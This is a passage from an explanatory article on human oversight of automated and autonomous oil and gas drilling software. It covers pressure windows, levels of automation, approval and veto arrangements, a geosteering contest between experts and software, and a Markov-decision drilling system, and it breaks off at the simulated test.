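# Human oversight of automated drilling: how it is built and whether it works

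## How wells are drilled and what software now decides

Automated drilling uses software to run the machines that bore oil, gas and geothermal wells. On many rigs, software now sets how hard the bit presses on the rock, how fast it turns and how much fluid the pumps send down the hole. On some wells it also steers the bit. Human oversight means that people monitor the system and have the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. These people work for several companies, and some work from an office in another state. The physics of a well determines what they have to watch for.

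### Rotary drilling

A rotary rig turns a bit at the bottom of a drill string, a column of steel pipe that the crew lengthens one pipe at a time as the hole deepens. Thick-walled pipes near the bottom, called drill collars, put weight on the bit. Pumps force drilling mud, which is water or oil mixed with additives, down the inside of the string and out through holes in the bit. The mud cools the bit and carries the broken rock (the cuttings) up the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the side of the hole. Equipment at the surface sieves out the cuttings so that the pumps can recirculate the mud.

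The driller runs these machines and is the first to respond to trouble in the well. The driller has three main controls. The first is weight on bit, the downward force on the rock, which the driller calculates from the drop in load on the hook that holds the string. When the bit is just off the bottom, the hook carries the string's whole hanging weight. As the driller lowers the string onto the rock, the load on the hook falls, and in a vertical hole a fall of 20,000 pounds means about 20,000 pounds of force on the bit. The second control is rotation speed, which comes from a motor at the top of the string. The third is pump rate, the volume of mud pumped each minute, which affects how well the mud lifts cuttings. Each control has a set-point, the value that the driller or a program tells the machine to hold. These settings largely determine the rate of penetration, the speed at which the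 hole deepens.

The mud has a second job, which is to hold back the fluids in the rock. Its pressure must stay above the pore pressure, the pressure of the oil, gas or water in the rock's pores, and below the fracture pressure, at which the rock cracks. The range between the two is the pressure window:

pore pressure < pressure of the mud column + friction from pumping < fracture pressure

When the pumps are off, the pressure of the mud in the well is easy to calculate. In US units, pressure in pounds per square inch equals 0.052 × mud weight in pounds per gallon × vertical depth in feet. At 10,000 feet, mud of 12 pounds per gallon therefore exerts 6,240 pounds per square inch, compared with 4,472 for seawater, which weighs 8.6 pounds per gallon. Many deepwater reservoirs need mud heavier than 12 pounds per gallon, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission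 on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a US inquiry into the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well, which killed 11 people. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, explains that where the pressure window is narrow, pumping mud or moving the pipe can by itself push the pressure past the fracture limit. In those conditions, an ordinary command to a pump or winch is also a decision about well pressure.

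If the pressure drops below the window, formation fluid flows into the well, which drillers call a kick. A gas kick is urgent because gas expands as it rises. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling calculated that 10 barrels of gas at 5,000 feet could become more than 1,000 at the surface. The crew can close the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well, but must do so before the gas passes it. An uncontrolled kick is a blowout. Too much pressure can also lead to a blowout. The rock fractures, mud drains into it, the mud column loses pressure, and fluid may then enter from another layer. When no mud weight suits both the deepest rock and the weaker rock above, the crew stops drilling and cements a steel lining, called casing, into the hole.

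The other common problem is stuck pipe. Cuttings that the mud has failed to lift can pack around the string, or the wall of the hole can collapse onto it. Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* that drilling too fast can leave cuttings behind, while drilling too slowly leaves bare rock unprotected for longer and gives it time to become unstable. A driller or program that slows down whenever there is doubt can therefore cause incidents as well as prevent them.

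All this happens out of sight, and most real-time measurements come from the top of the well, with very sparse data from below. Tools near the bit commonly send their readings as pressure pulses through the mud, which carry little information per second, and cuttings and gas can be detected at the surface only after the mud has carried them up the whole annulus. The string is also so long and slender that a change at the top takes time to settle at the bottom. Software has to estimate what it cannot measure, and the estimates can disagree. For example, Cayeux and colleagues note that the friction between pipe and hole calculated from lifting the string may differ from the friction calculated from rotating it, because a bed of cuttings resists the two movements differently.

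### The companies and the word "operator"

The operating company plans and pays for the well but seldom owns the rig. Penn State's teaching material describes two main types of drilling contract. Under the more common type, the day-rate contract, the operating company's engineers design the well, and the company leases the rig and its crew from a drilling contractor at a fixed price per day. Service companies supply specialised work such as steering, cementing and, increasingly, software. The driller usually works for the contractor. On the day of the Macondo blowout, seven of the 126 people aboard the rig worked for BP, the operating company, and 79 worked for Transocean, the contractor. BP's two well site leaders, who each worked a 12-hour shift, observed the work for the company.

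Many companies also run a remote centre, where specialists monitor data from rigs and sometimes send them commands. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has one that covers more than 120 rigs, according to Offshore Engineer's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026).

The word "operator" has two meanings. In law and in most industry writing, it means the operating company. BP was the legal operator at Macondo, although it did not operate the rig in any ordinary sense. Writers on automation often use the word for the person at the controls. In Nabors' *Predictive Drilling Improves Average ROP by 17%* (2024), a large drilling contractor's case study of a software product, the "Operator" is the customer. Wethe (2024), in *U.S. oil companies use AI for faster shale drilling*, wrote of the same software "locking out the human operator", meaning the driller. A rule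 that the operator must be able to stop the system could therefore be read as referring to either the company or the driller.

### What the operating company wants

Operator intent is what the operating company wants from the well: its target, its limits on risk, and its priorities when speed and safety conflict. Others on the job may want something else. Drillers told JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, that they were responding to incentives to drill faster, and the magazine reported that bonuses in shale fields depended on speed. Cam Matthews, a fellow of the research company C-FER, said the rush to drill as many holes as possible distracted companies from hole quality. A fast but crooked hole can earn the crew its bonus and leave the operating company with a well that is harder to line and to produce from. The operating company often agreed to that bonus itself, so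 its own contract can conflict with its intent.

Software has an equivalent of the bonus in the score it maximises. Predictive Drilling, which Nabors runs together with the software firm Corva, picks set-points by a weighted score, and the trade magazine E&P published the default weights soon after the launch in 2023. In outline:

score = 0.7 × gain in rate of penetration + 0.2 × fall in mechanical specific energy + 0.1 × fall in rotational energy

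Mechanical specific energy is the energy the rig spends per unit of rock removed. Users can change the weights in the score, and separate filters limit vibration, but the default score does not include the smoothness of the hole or its distance from the planned path. An operating company that cares most about a smooth hole therefore gets software tuned mainly for speed unless someone changes how the score is calculated.

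Supplier and customer may also disagree about who should choose the settings. Rodrigo Gallo, of the service company Schlumberger (now SLB), recalled in JPT's *Drilling automation* that when his firm said it needed to set the drilling parameters, the operating company answered, "No, no, no, that is my well." The question matters more when the supplier is paid by results, and Tatiana Borges of Nabors told Whitfield (2026), in *Nabors, Corva advance digital partnership with integration of edge computing and AI*, that performance-based contracts were becoming more common. She added that Nabors' systems calculated rate of penetration in ten different ways. Two companies that agree to reward speed may therefore still not have agreed on how to measure it.

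### Advice, automation and autonomy

An advisory system recommends a set-point and leaves the driller to enter it. An automated system carries out set tasks or holds set values without a person acting each time. An autonomous system also chooses how to respond to situations nobody scripted. Cayeux and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy in the same way. Engineers have a finer scale of ten levels, but these three categories are enough to sort most products.

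An advisory tool may need only a connection to the rig's controls to become an automated one. Corva's tool at first only gave advice, and distracted drillers often didn't use it. Nabors and Corva then connected it to the rig, so that it starts changing the set-points when the driller presses a button. In 2026 the companies still supply an advisory-only version of their combined platform for rigs without Nabors' control software. Borges told Whitfield that some customers want only this version because they aren't ready to let the software control the pumps and hoist.

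Akkaoui (2026) writes for SLB, which sells automated drilling systems, but concedes in *Where automation ends and truly autonomous drilling begins* that many products marketed as "autonomous" still depend on predefined workflows, human supervision or isolated control loops. Akkaoui imagines a rig with several good automated systems that do not coordinate. One program increases drilling speed, which makes it hard for another to steer the well back to its planned path. Cuttings build up, and the risk of stuck pipe rises. The driller has to keep slowing one program so that another can work, until drilling by hand almost seems easier.

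Akkaoui proposes a single system that balances the competing objectives and halts any command that would breach the operating limits. People would set those objectives and limits, supervise, and step in for exceptions. The driller would no longer have to balance the objectives, but the trade-off between speed and risk, which is the core of operator intent, would move into software, where a driller may see the result without the reasons. People would also still have to handle the most difficult situations, which Akkaoui says arise when conditions underground change unexpectedly, objectives conflict or data quality deteriorates, and which make up a small share of the work but have a disproportionate effect on safety and cost.

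Cayeux and colleagues built an autonomous drilling system, tried it on a simulated rig, and kept the driller as the fallback if automatic recovery fails. They reasoned that a space mission might have to do without people, whereas a drilling operation can always rely on having someone there. But that person may not be ready to take over after watching for hours.

### Systems in the field in 2025 and 2026

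ExxonMobil's newest rigs in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico automate pipe handling. Dang (2026), in *Exxon turns to automated drilling in the Permian*, reported that two of the company's 30-plus rigs there had robotic arms that position the pipe and connect it to the drill string. Exxon plans to equip half its fleet this way by 2028. A contractor in a small office on the rig operates the machinery through on-screen controls, and the rig's employees consult Exxon's operations team in Houston about the precise movements. People have left the rig floor, where accidents are most common, but they still direct each operation.

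The Nabors and Corva system goes further and chooses the settings for the bit itself. Once the driller switches it on, the program analyzes the most recent 250 feet of hole, vibration readings and the settings that worked in nearby wells. It then simulates which weight on bit, rotation speed and differential pressure would drill best within minimum and maximum limits. (Differential pressure is the extra pump pressure that builds up when a mud-driven motor above the bit works against the rock.) The program runs on remote servers and sends the chosen values to the rig's control system, which applies them.

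Wethe described this in March 2024 from Nabors' control room in Houston, as the software ran a rig in North Dakota. Rafael Guedes, a Nabors director, estimated that it would spare the driller about 5,000 commands on the well. "Now you can use your brain power for something else," he said. A photograph in Transport Topics' *AI Promises Faster Oil Drilling and More US Crude Supply* shows a wellbore placement specialist supporting the automation from the same room. Borges told E&P that the software could run up to 85 percent of the time, with planned shut-offs for certain procedures, and Nabors reported average use of 78 percent on six North American wells in late 2023. Control therefore passes routinely between the software and the driller, even when nothing has gone wrong.

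According to Whitfield, the version in the field since March 2026 has new dashboards that show the crew the program's outputs, such as the best rate of penetration and the adjustments to set-points. Until then, only engineers at Nabors' remote centres used those outputs, and the person who switched the software on worked without the information behind its choices.

Offshore, the service company Halliburton has combined more functions. In February 2025, Halliburton and the software firm Sekal announced a well for Equinor on the Norwegian continental shelf where a "single push of a button" started automatic steering and control of the rig's machines. Software models of the well kept both within safe limits. On an ExxonMobil well off Guyana, the two firms' software interpreted the rock around the bit, steered to stay inside the reservoir and ran the rig. Oil & Gas Online's *ExxonMobil And Halliburton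 Achieve World's First Fully Closed-Loop Automated Geological Well Placement* (2026) reports that about 470 metres of the reservoir section were drilled with active automated steering.

In July 2026 Halliburton (2026) announced a deepwater exploration well off Indonesia for the Italian energy company Eni. Software linked the rig's surface equipment, well placement, downhole hydraulics and the controls for managed pressure drilling, in which the crew seals the top of the annulus and adjusts a valve on the returning mud. This method allows quick corrections when the pressure window is narrow. A single program coordinated drilling and tripping (pulling the string out of the hole and running it back in). Drilling and pressure management had traditionally been separate jobs.

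Joining them makes physical sense because pump rate and pipe movement both change the pressure in the well. But it also gives one program influence over the pace of drilling and the first defence against a kick. If the program's estimate of conditions in the well is wrong, both may go wrong at once. It is unclear how much a person could do about that on the Eni well, because neither Halliburton nor World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026) described what the driller watched, which commands needed approval or how anyone could override the system.

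### When oversight is effective

A person at the controls may still be unable to provide effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a danger only if some available action would avert it and the person can carry out that action, knows it is needed and wants to take it. From this they derive four conditions, and they consider oversight effective if and only if the person meets all of them.

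Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A person who can only watch lacks it, as does one who has only what the authors call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. A person may also lack it if the chance to intervene lasts only a split second. A driller who can halt the pumps has causal power over the well, but loses much of it if the warning comes after gas has passed the blowout preventer.

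Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and pick an action that reduces it. Much of this knowledge is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This is hard in drilling even without software, because few measurements come from the bottom of the hole. Software that keeps adjusting the set-points makes it harder, because a change in pump pressure may come from the well or from the program's own last command.

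Self-control, in this account, is the ability to decide on an action and follow it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens both attention and knowledge. It is especially likely when the system is reliable, because turning to other tasks is then rational. The spare mental capacity that Guedes offered drillers is a real benefit, but it may also lead them to stop checking the system.

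People have fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk while giving other interests their due weight. In the paper's example of a conflict, a manager must both hire the strongest candidates and guard against unfair selection by the software. A driller who earns a bonus for speed faces a similar conflict when supervising software that optimizes for speed. On a well, the driller's intentions can be judged largely against operator intent, provided someone has told the driller what it is.

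The definition deliberately does not specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because that depends on the job, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By that reasoning, a driller who could not have known that the software was wrong is not morally responsible for failing to stop it, even if the job description assigns that duty to the driller.

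Sterz and colleagues' definition of effective oversight does not fully fit drilling, because they wrote it for individuals. Several people can share responsibility if each meets the conditions, but the definition does not cover a group whose members meet them only together, although Sterz and colleagues say it could be adapted to do so. On an automated well, the driller can stop the machines, an engineer in a remote centre may understand the software best, and the operating company's staff know how much risk it will accept. Unless they can reach one another before conditions in the well change, none of them has everything that effective oversight requires.

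## Deciding which decisions a person keeps

An operating company has to settle who has the final say over each kind of decision on an automated well, and often over each part of a decision. One rule for the whole rig would not work, because some decisions must be made in seconds and others take days. Even the autonomous system that Cayeux and colleagues built only drills ahead between connections (the pauses in which the crew adds a pipe). Its designers left out steering, tripping, managed pressure drilling and well control.

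### The parts of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Drilling engineers mostly use a similar list from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999): monitoring, generating options, choosing one and acting on it.

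Restarting the pumps after a connection involves monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. While the pumps are off, the still mud thickens into a gel, and restarting too quickly sends a surge of pressure down the hole that could fracture the rock. Monitoring means watching the pump pressure and the flow coming back from the well, and generating options means working out how fast the pumps could come up. The driller or the software then chooses a rate and a moment to start, and sends the commands. A driller who picks the moment but leaves the rate to software keeps a useful part of the decision, because the driller can see whether the crew is clear of the equipment.

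Endsley and Kaber tested such divisions on 30 people in a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. After a failure, however, they recovered less well if the computer had been acting for them. Performance was also significantly worse when person and computer drew up the options together than when either did it alone. Letting the computer choose lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. The task wasn't drilling, so the effects may differ in size there. Still, the results are a reason to consider which part of a job the software takes over, as well as how much of it.

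### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation in drilling has ten levels. Florence, Chapman and colleagues took it from Endsley and Kaber in *Drilling Systems Automation* (2013), which others usually cite under the name of co-author John Macpherson.

| Level | Monitoring | Options | Choice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
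| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
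| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The Nabors and Corva software would sit at about level 9 while it is on, since it picks and applies the settings as the driller watches. Human control does not shrink at every step up the scale. At level 6 the person shares the choice with the computer, while at level 7 the person makes the choice, but only among options that the computer has drawn up. The scale leaves out how long the person has to act, how much harm a mistake would do, and who the person is. On a well, that could be the driller, a remote engineer or the operating company's supervisor.

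Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects in a paper on the STS Roundtable site that one-dimensional scales fit only cases where more automation must mean less human control. Lecture notes by Macpherson for the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describe a counterexample in drilling, software that keeps the pressure in the well within bounds by capping how fast the driller can move the pipe. The cap is automation, but the driller still decides when to move the pipe and, below the cap, how fast.

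There is also little evidence that the level of automation predicts how well people will perform in complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning revisited a review of 18 experiments and noted that only four had used anyone other than students. Those four showed no consistent pattern. In their own simulator experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, performance did not vary with the level of automation, but situation awareness rose with it.

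Drilling engineers had already lost interest in the levels of automation. Jamieson attended an SPE workshop in September 2014 where Clinton Chapman of Schlumberger, who co-wrote the 2013 drilling paper, asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Chapman then told Jamieson that the concept was not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation. Several airlines had reached a similar view after writing fixed levels into their policies, because pilots switch functions on and off in combinations that do not follow a fixed order. A rig crew can do the same, for example by running automatic pumps while steering by hand.

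Competing scales add to the confusion. JPT's *Automation-Adoption Approach Maps Human/System Interaction* (2019) describes a nine-point scale from an industry roadmap, while JPT's *Level 3 Automation Achieved in Rotary-Steerable-System Downhole Control* rates a steering tool at level 3 on a five-level scale. On the ten-level scale, level 3 would leave every choice to a person, so a company that asks suppliers for "level 3" needs to say which scale it means.

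The newest scheme measures autonomy instead. John de Wardt, a drilling consultant, told JPT that companies were calling systems autonomous when they were not. De Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues, in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*, responded by putting numbers on ten traits:

- complexity of the environment
- complexity of the problem
- mission
- risk management
- dynamic planning
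- situation awareness
- decision-making
- execution
- learning from experience
- interaction with other agents, including people

This covers much that the ten levels leave out, especially uncertainty and risk. It also allows an autonomous system to work alongside people, as long as the system keeps independent authority to decide and act. Cayeux told DigiWells (2023), a Norwegian research centre, that such a system decides for itself whether and how to use outside advice.

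That is a reasonable definition of autonomy, but it raises a problem for oversight, because the software has to treat a driller's instruction to stop as an order, not advice. The ten traits describe the software and its task, so a high score doesn't determine whether the company should hand over a decision or who is responsible for the result.

### Approval, veto and review

A simpler scheme is easier to use on a rig. *The Role of the Human Operator In future drilling operations* (2013), a presentation by the rig equipment maker NOV, labels each task "manual", "approve", "veto" or "auto". A person must do manual tasks. The control system can do "approve" tasks once a person agrees, does "veto" tasks unless a person objects, and does "auto" tasks without human intervention. Because each task has its own label, the same rig can require approval to screw pipes together but not to hold a set-point.

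If the person does nothing, software that needs approval waits, while software subject to a veto goes ahead. Approval suits decisions that can safely wait, such as a change to the planned path while the bit is off bottom. It works badly when conditions are getting worse, because they keep worsening while the software waits. Frequent requests also encourage automation bias, because a driller who has approved 200 sensible proposals may stop reading them.

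With a veto, the software acts unless the driller objects. This avoids delay, but nobody can tell afterwards whether a driller who didn't object agreed, failed to notice or was busy elsewhere. The driller also has to understand what the software is about to do. Rodica Mihai, a researcher at the Norwegian research centre NORCE, told Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, that autonomous drilling systems must give people a genuine understanding of the situation as well as the means to control it.

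Under a third arrangement, people set the goals and limits beforehand and review the results later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and then retrain or redesign the system. Later review is systemic. It can reveal that the software has been wearing out bits over ten wells, which a driller on one shift would probably miss, but it cannot undo a fracture the software has already caused. It therefore suits frequent decisions that are individually minor.

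### Choosing between them

Time rules out some arrangements at once. In NOV's design, commands to the machines need a response within ten milliseconds, so nobody could approve each one. A veto is real only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < time until the harm is done

Suppose, using invented figures, that software raises the pump rate too quickly and the pressure will reach the fracture limit in ten seconds. A driller who needs fifteen seconds to notice and react cannot intervene in time. A limit in the software has to keep the pressure below the fracture limit, and the driller has to exercise authority earlier, by deciding when the pumps start.

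Thorogood (2014), in *A Driller's View of the Cross-over between Aviation and Drilling*, arranged drilling decisions on a scale from a tenth of a second to ten million seconds, or almost four months. The machine makes the fastest decisions, followed by the driller, the drilling supervisor, and finally the wider rig team and the onshore centres. Decisions about drilling speed span much of the scale. An automatic driller constantly makes small corrections, the driller tunes the settings more slowly, and the decision to pull out of the hole for a new bit takes longer still. Thorogood's chart associates slower decisions with more formal control of changes and potentially greater safety consequences. A kick is an exception because it is both fast and dangerous.

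Thorogood also compared drilling with aviation, the source of much of the thinking about automation. Aircraft are fully instrumented, usually fly in a steady state and obey known laws, and their crews follow standard worldwide procedures. Drilling is rarely steady, the rock is uncertain, and suppliers and chains of command change from job to job. An arrangement that gives a pilot enough time and information may therefore fail on a rig, even if the decision takes just as long. Thorogood did not conclude that drillers should keep every decision. When an airliner lost nearly all its power over New York in 2009, automated flight controls kept it stable so the crew could work on the problem.

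Whether a person should approve an action also depends on whether it can be undone. A driller can reverse a change in rotation speed that causes vibration, but can't undo a fracture in the rock or easily remove cemented casing. Prior approval is worth the delay when an action is permanent and waiting is safe. If inaction could cause permanent harm, the person or system that can act fastest needs authority to act without asking.

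Poor measurements call for caution, but they don't automatically favour leaving the decision to a person, who is often reading the same gauges. People have an advantage when they know something the software doesn't, such as what the cuttings look like or what went wrong on the neighbouring well. Mihai pointed out that systems with different data and models may assess the same situation differently. When they do, a company could require a person's approval for actions that normally go ahead unless vetoed, until someone has found out why the systems disagree.

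Whether people or software make better decisions depends on what the company means by better. Macpherson's notes for SPE describe a test of automated drilling on six wells in the Bakken shale. The fastest well was still a manually drilled one, but drilling times varied much less with automation. A company that wants a speed record would therefore keep its best driller at the controls, but one that has to budget for 50 wells may prefer the software because its drilling times are more predictable.

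### The geosteering experiment

Geosteering, which means adjusting a well's path in response to measurements of the rock around the bit, offers a rare direct comparison between experts and software. In *Man vs machine*, Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues (2020) ran a contest at a 2019 workshop in Stavanger, Norway, between geoscientists and DSS-1, a decision system that members of the team had built. The workshop had 75 participants, and 55 entries completed all three rounds. The researchers excluded entries that never reached the sand or had software trouble, which left 29 people and DSS-1.

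Each contestant steered imaginary wells on a phone or other device. The rock had five alternating layers of shale and sand, and the two sand layers were the targets. Contestants did not know exactly where the layers were. They saw 120 possible versions of the geology overlaid on one another, and after each step the program updated all 120 using readings from a simulated tool near the bit. Each well allowed up to 14 decisions. At each one, the contestant could adjust the direction by up to two degrees or stop drilling.

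The score stood in for the well's financial value. Each metre drilled in sand earned points equal to the layer's thickness in metres, doubled in a "sweet spot" 0.5 to 1.5 metres below the layer's top. Every metre drilled, in sand or not, cost 0.086 points. In a five-metre layer, a metre of hole earned five points, or ten in the sweet spot, so the cost of drilling hardly mattered. People could test a planned path against the 120 versions and see the range of likely scores.

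DSS-1 had the same information. For every version of the geology, it worked out the best path to the end of the well. It then chose its next step by an average:

next step = the step with the highest average, over 120 versions, of (value of the next segment + 0.9 × value of the best path after it)

The factor of 0.9 gave later segments less weight, to allow for the information the system would gain before reaching them. A single decision could take up to 100,000 evaluations of the score, which a computer can do in seconds.

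After 15 minutes of practice, the contestants had about six minutes for each round. DSS-1 averaged 72.5 percent of the best possible score and beat 28 of the 29 people. The winner averaged 78.6 percent, the median person 51.7 percent and the lowest 34.9 percent. Another person also beat DSS-1, with 73.6 percent, but the researchers had excluded that entry because of technical problems. The winner's lead came from the first round, where they scored 92 percent and DSS-1 scored 62. DSS-1 scored 78 percent in each of the other two rounds, compared with 75 and 68 for the winner, and nobody beat it in more than one round.

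The second and third rounds were secretly identical, to test consistency. DSS-1 drilled the same well both times. Only two people kept their two paths within half a metre of each other on average, and both had fairly low totals. One contestant scored 79 percent and then 21 percent on the same rock. Luck played a large part, because anyone who committed early to one of the two sand layers had an even chance of picking the better one. By guessing alone, about four of the 30 contestants would have aimed for the right layer in all three rounds.

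The task suited the algorithm in several ways. The researchers drew the "true" geology from the same statistical distribution as the 120 versions, so the rock was always of a kind that DSS-1's model allowed for. The score was explicit and complete, whereas on a real well a geologist may also worry about a crooked hole or a fault that isn't in the model. The people worked with an unfamiliar screen and had about 26 seconds per decision if they used all 14. They also could not use the local knowledge that companies employ them for.

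Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues (2020) are more cautious in a later paper on the same contest, *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering*. They would expect experts to outperform the system in real geosteering, and they report from interviews that the competition led some participants to take more risk than they would on a real well. Neither that expectation nor its opposite has been tested. The team released its platform as a benchmark, and Alyaev and Bratvold later worked on newer algorithms. In *High-Precision Geosteering via Reinforcement Learning and Particle Filters*, Muhammad, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) combined software that learns by trial and error with a method for tracking many possible states of the rock. Still, the 2019 contest appears to be the only direct comparison with a group of experts.

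It supports letting software propose a path once people have agreed on the geology and the score. It offers no evidence on whether a geologist with a veto would improve the results, because nobody in the contest supervised DSS-1. A geologist might catch a case the model does not cover, or might overrule good steps on a hunch.

### Five decisions on one well

The table applies these tests to an ordinary well. Its times and recommendations are illustrative, and the engineers on a real well would need to set their own.

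| Decision | Time scale | Main considerations | Recommended arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rotation speed | Seconds to minutes | Easy to reverse; vibration at the bit is harder to measure than speed at the surface | Software acts within limits; driller has a veto; engineers review each section of hole |
| Starting pumps after a connection | Seconds to a few minutes | A surge could fracture the rock faster than a person can react | Driller approves the start; software controls the rate and stops at set limits; driller can stop it at any time |
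| Steering | Seconds to minutes for corrections; up to hours for a new path | Small corrections are frequent; a new path depends on uncertain geology | Tool makes corrections; software proposes new paths; operating company's geologist and directional specialist approve them |
| Setting casing early | Hours to days | Practically permanent; may narrow the rest of the well | Software compares options; operating company's engineers decide with the rig team |
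| Shutting in a kick | Seconds to minutes | Delay may be disastrous; a false alarm usually costs time | Software warns; driller closes the well without asking; supervisor approves reopening |

It helps to divide a decision such as steering into parts. Replanning a well path involves several teams and suits a remote centre, while tools at the bit have to work largely alone because they can receive only a few commands from the surface (JPT, 2026). If steering were treated as a single decision, either a geologist would have to approve every small correction or a tool would choose the reservoir target.

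Closing a well during a kick and reopening it afterward need different rules. The driller should be able to close it alone, even at the risk of being wrong, and software that can also close it may serve as a backup. Reopening it is rarely urgent, and a mistake could let gas up the well, so a second person should agree first.

These arrangements also have to change as conditions in the well change. If the vibration readings fail, a veto over rotation speed is of little use, and the driller may need to approve each change or take over. Thorogood recommends keeping authority and responsibility closely linked. In practice, a driller who answers for the well's safety should be free to take a decision back from the software at any time. The operating company should have to agree before the software is given more authority than the plan allows.

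## Writing the company's aims into the system

An autonomous system can follow the operating company's aims only if someone has turned them into a quantity that it can calculate and compare. Cayeux and colleagues chose time. Their system looks for the series of actions with the lowest expected time to section depth, the planned end of the current stretch of hole:

expected time to section depth = time for the actions + sum, over all possible incidents, of (probability of the incident × time to fix it)

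Caution comes from including the probability of problems in the expected time. Drilling faster reduces the time the actions take, but it also makes stuck pipe more likely, which increases the expected repair time.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that plan A takes 40 hours and has a 10% chance of an incident that would take 60 hours to fix. Plan B, which is gentler, takes 44 hours and has a 2% chance of the same incident.

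Plan A: 40 + (0.10 × 60) = 46 hours

Plan B: 44 + (0.02 × 60) = 45.2 hours

The system picks plan B by less than an hour. If its model puts the risk in plan A at 5% instead of 10%, plan A scores 40 + (0.05 × 60) = 43 hours and wins, although the well is the same. Plan A wins whenever its estimated risk is below about 8.7%, so mistaking a 10% risk for 8% is enough to change the choice.

A driller whose screen shows only "plan A, 43 hours" cannot catch this. A supervisor needs to see the working time and the time added for risk separately, the probability and repair time used to calculate the risk, and the score of the next-best plan. The break-even figure of 8.7% is especially useful, because an experienced supervisor may have a view on whether the chance of getting stuck in this hole is really below that. The supervisor also needs to know where the 5% came from, including how recently anyone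 measured the friction in the well and what happened on neighbouring wells.

The mistake would take time to show up in the results. Even if the true risk is 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten wells in a row will have no incident. The operating company could easily take such a run as proof that the model was right.

### How the system chooses its next action

Cayeux and colleagues treat drilling as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices whose results are uncertain. The description consists of the states the well can be in, the available actions, the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and the cost of each action in each state. From these the computer works out a policy, which is a rule that gives the best action for every state. It starts with rough costs for all the states and recalculates them until they settle, using this relation:

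expected cost from this state = cost of the next action + average expected cost from the states that may follow

The average gives more weight to more likely states. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the well got there. This assumption makes the calculation manageable, though Cayeux and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a limitation.

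A full description of the well, with the pressure, temperature and cuttings at every depth, would still make the problem far too large to solve, so the researchers reduced the state to the hole depth and three kinds of friction. Sliding friction affects the hook load as the string moves up or down, rotational friction affects the surface torque, and annular friction affects the pump pressure. High or rising friction suggests that the hole is in poor condition, often because cuttings are building up.

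The state includes both the real value of each friction and the system's estimate of it. The system can measure friction only occasionally, and the real value drifts between measurements. The system therefore fits a straight line to recent measurements and assumes the real value follows a bell curve around that line.

The friction estimates also determine when the automatic fault responses interrupt drilling. If the real friction is well above the estimate, a response may stop the work and delay the well. If the estimate is too high, the responses do not trigger and the well is poorly protected. A system that counted only the time lost to interruptions would therefore score best by overestimating friction. Cayeux and colleagues prevent this by also counting the stuck pipe and other damage that a late response allows.

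At each decision, the system can drill, reciprocate or run a friction test. It can drill at full speed or take 10 to 40 seconds longer per metre. Reciprocating means moving the drill string up and down while pumping and rotating, which shifts cuttings up the hole. In a friction test, the system lifts and lowers the string without rotating it. The test does not deepen the hole and can itself lead to stuck pipe, but it improves the estimate of sliding friction. Reciprocating and testing take less extra time just before a connection, when the string has to come up anyway.

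The team ran a drilling simulator for five days to learn how each action changes friction, which produced ten simulated sections and about 100 examples of each type of action. The incident risks came from a separate model, in which an incident's probability and repair time rise as the measured load, torque or pressure moves further from its expected value. Learning these risks from simulation too would require simulating incidents realistically, which Cayeux and colleagues consider difficult because incidents arise from complex interactions between equipment, mud and rock. The incident risks, which decide between plans like A and B, are therefore among the hardest figures to check.

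### The simulated test

The team tested the system on a virtual rig that combined a detailed well simulator with an industrial drilling control system. The task was to drill a 300-metre section, 8½ inches in diameter, to a target depth of 1,300 metres.

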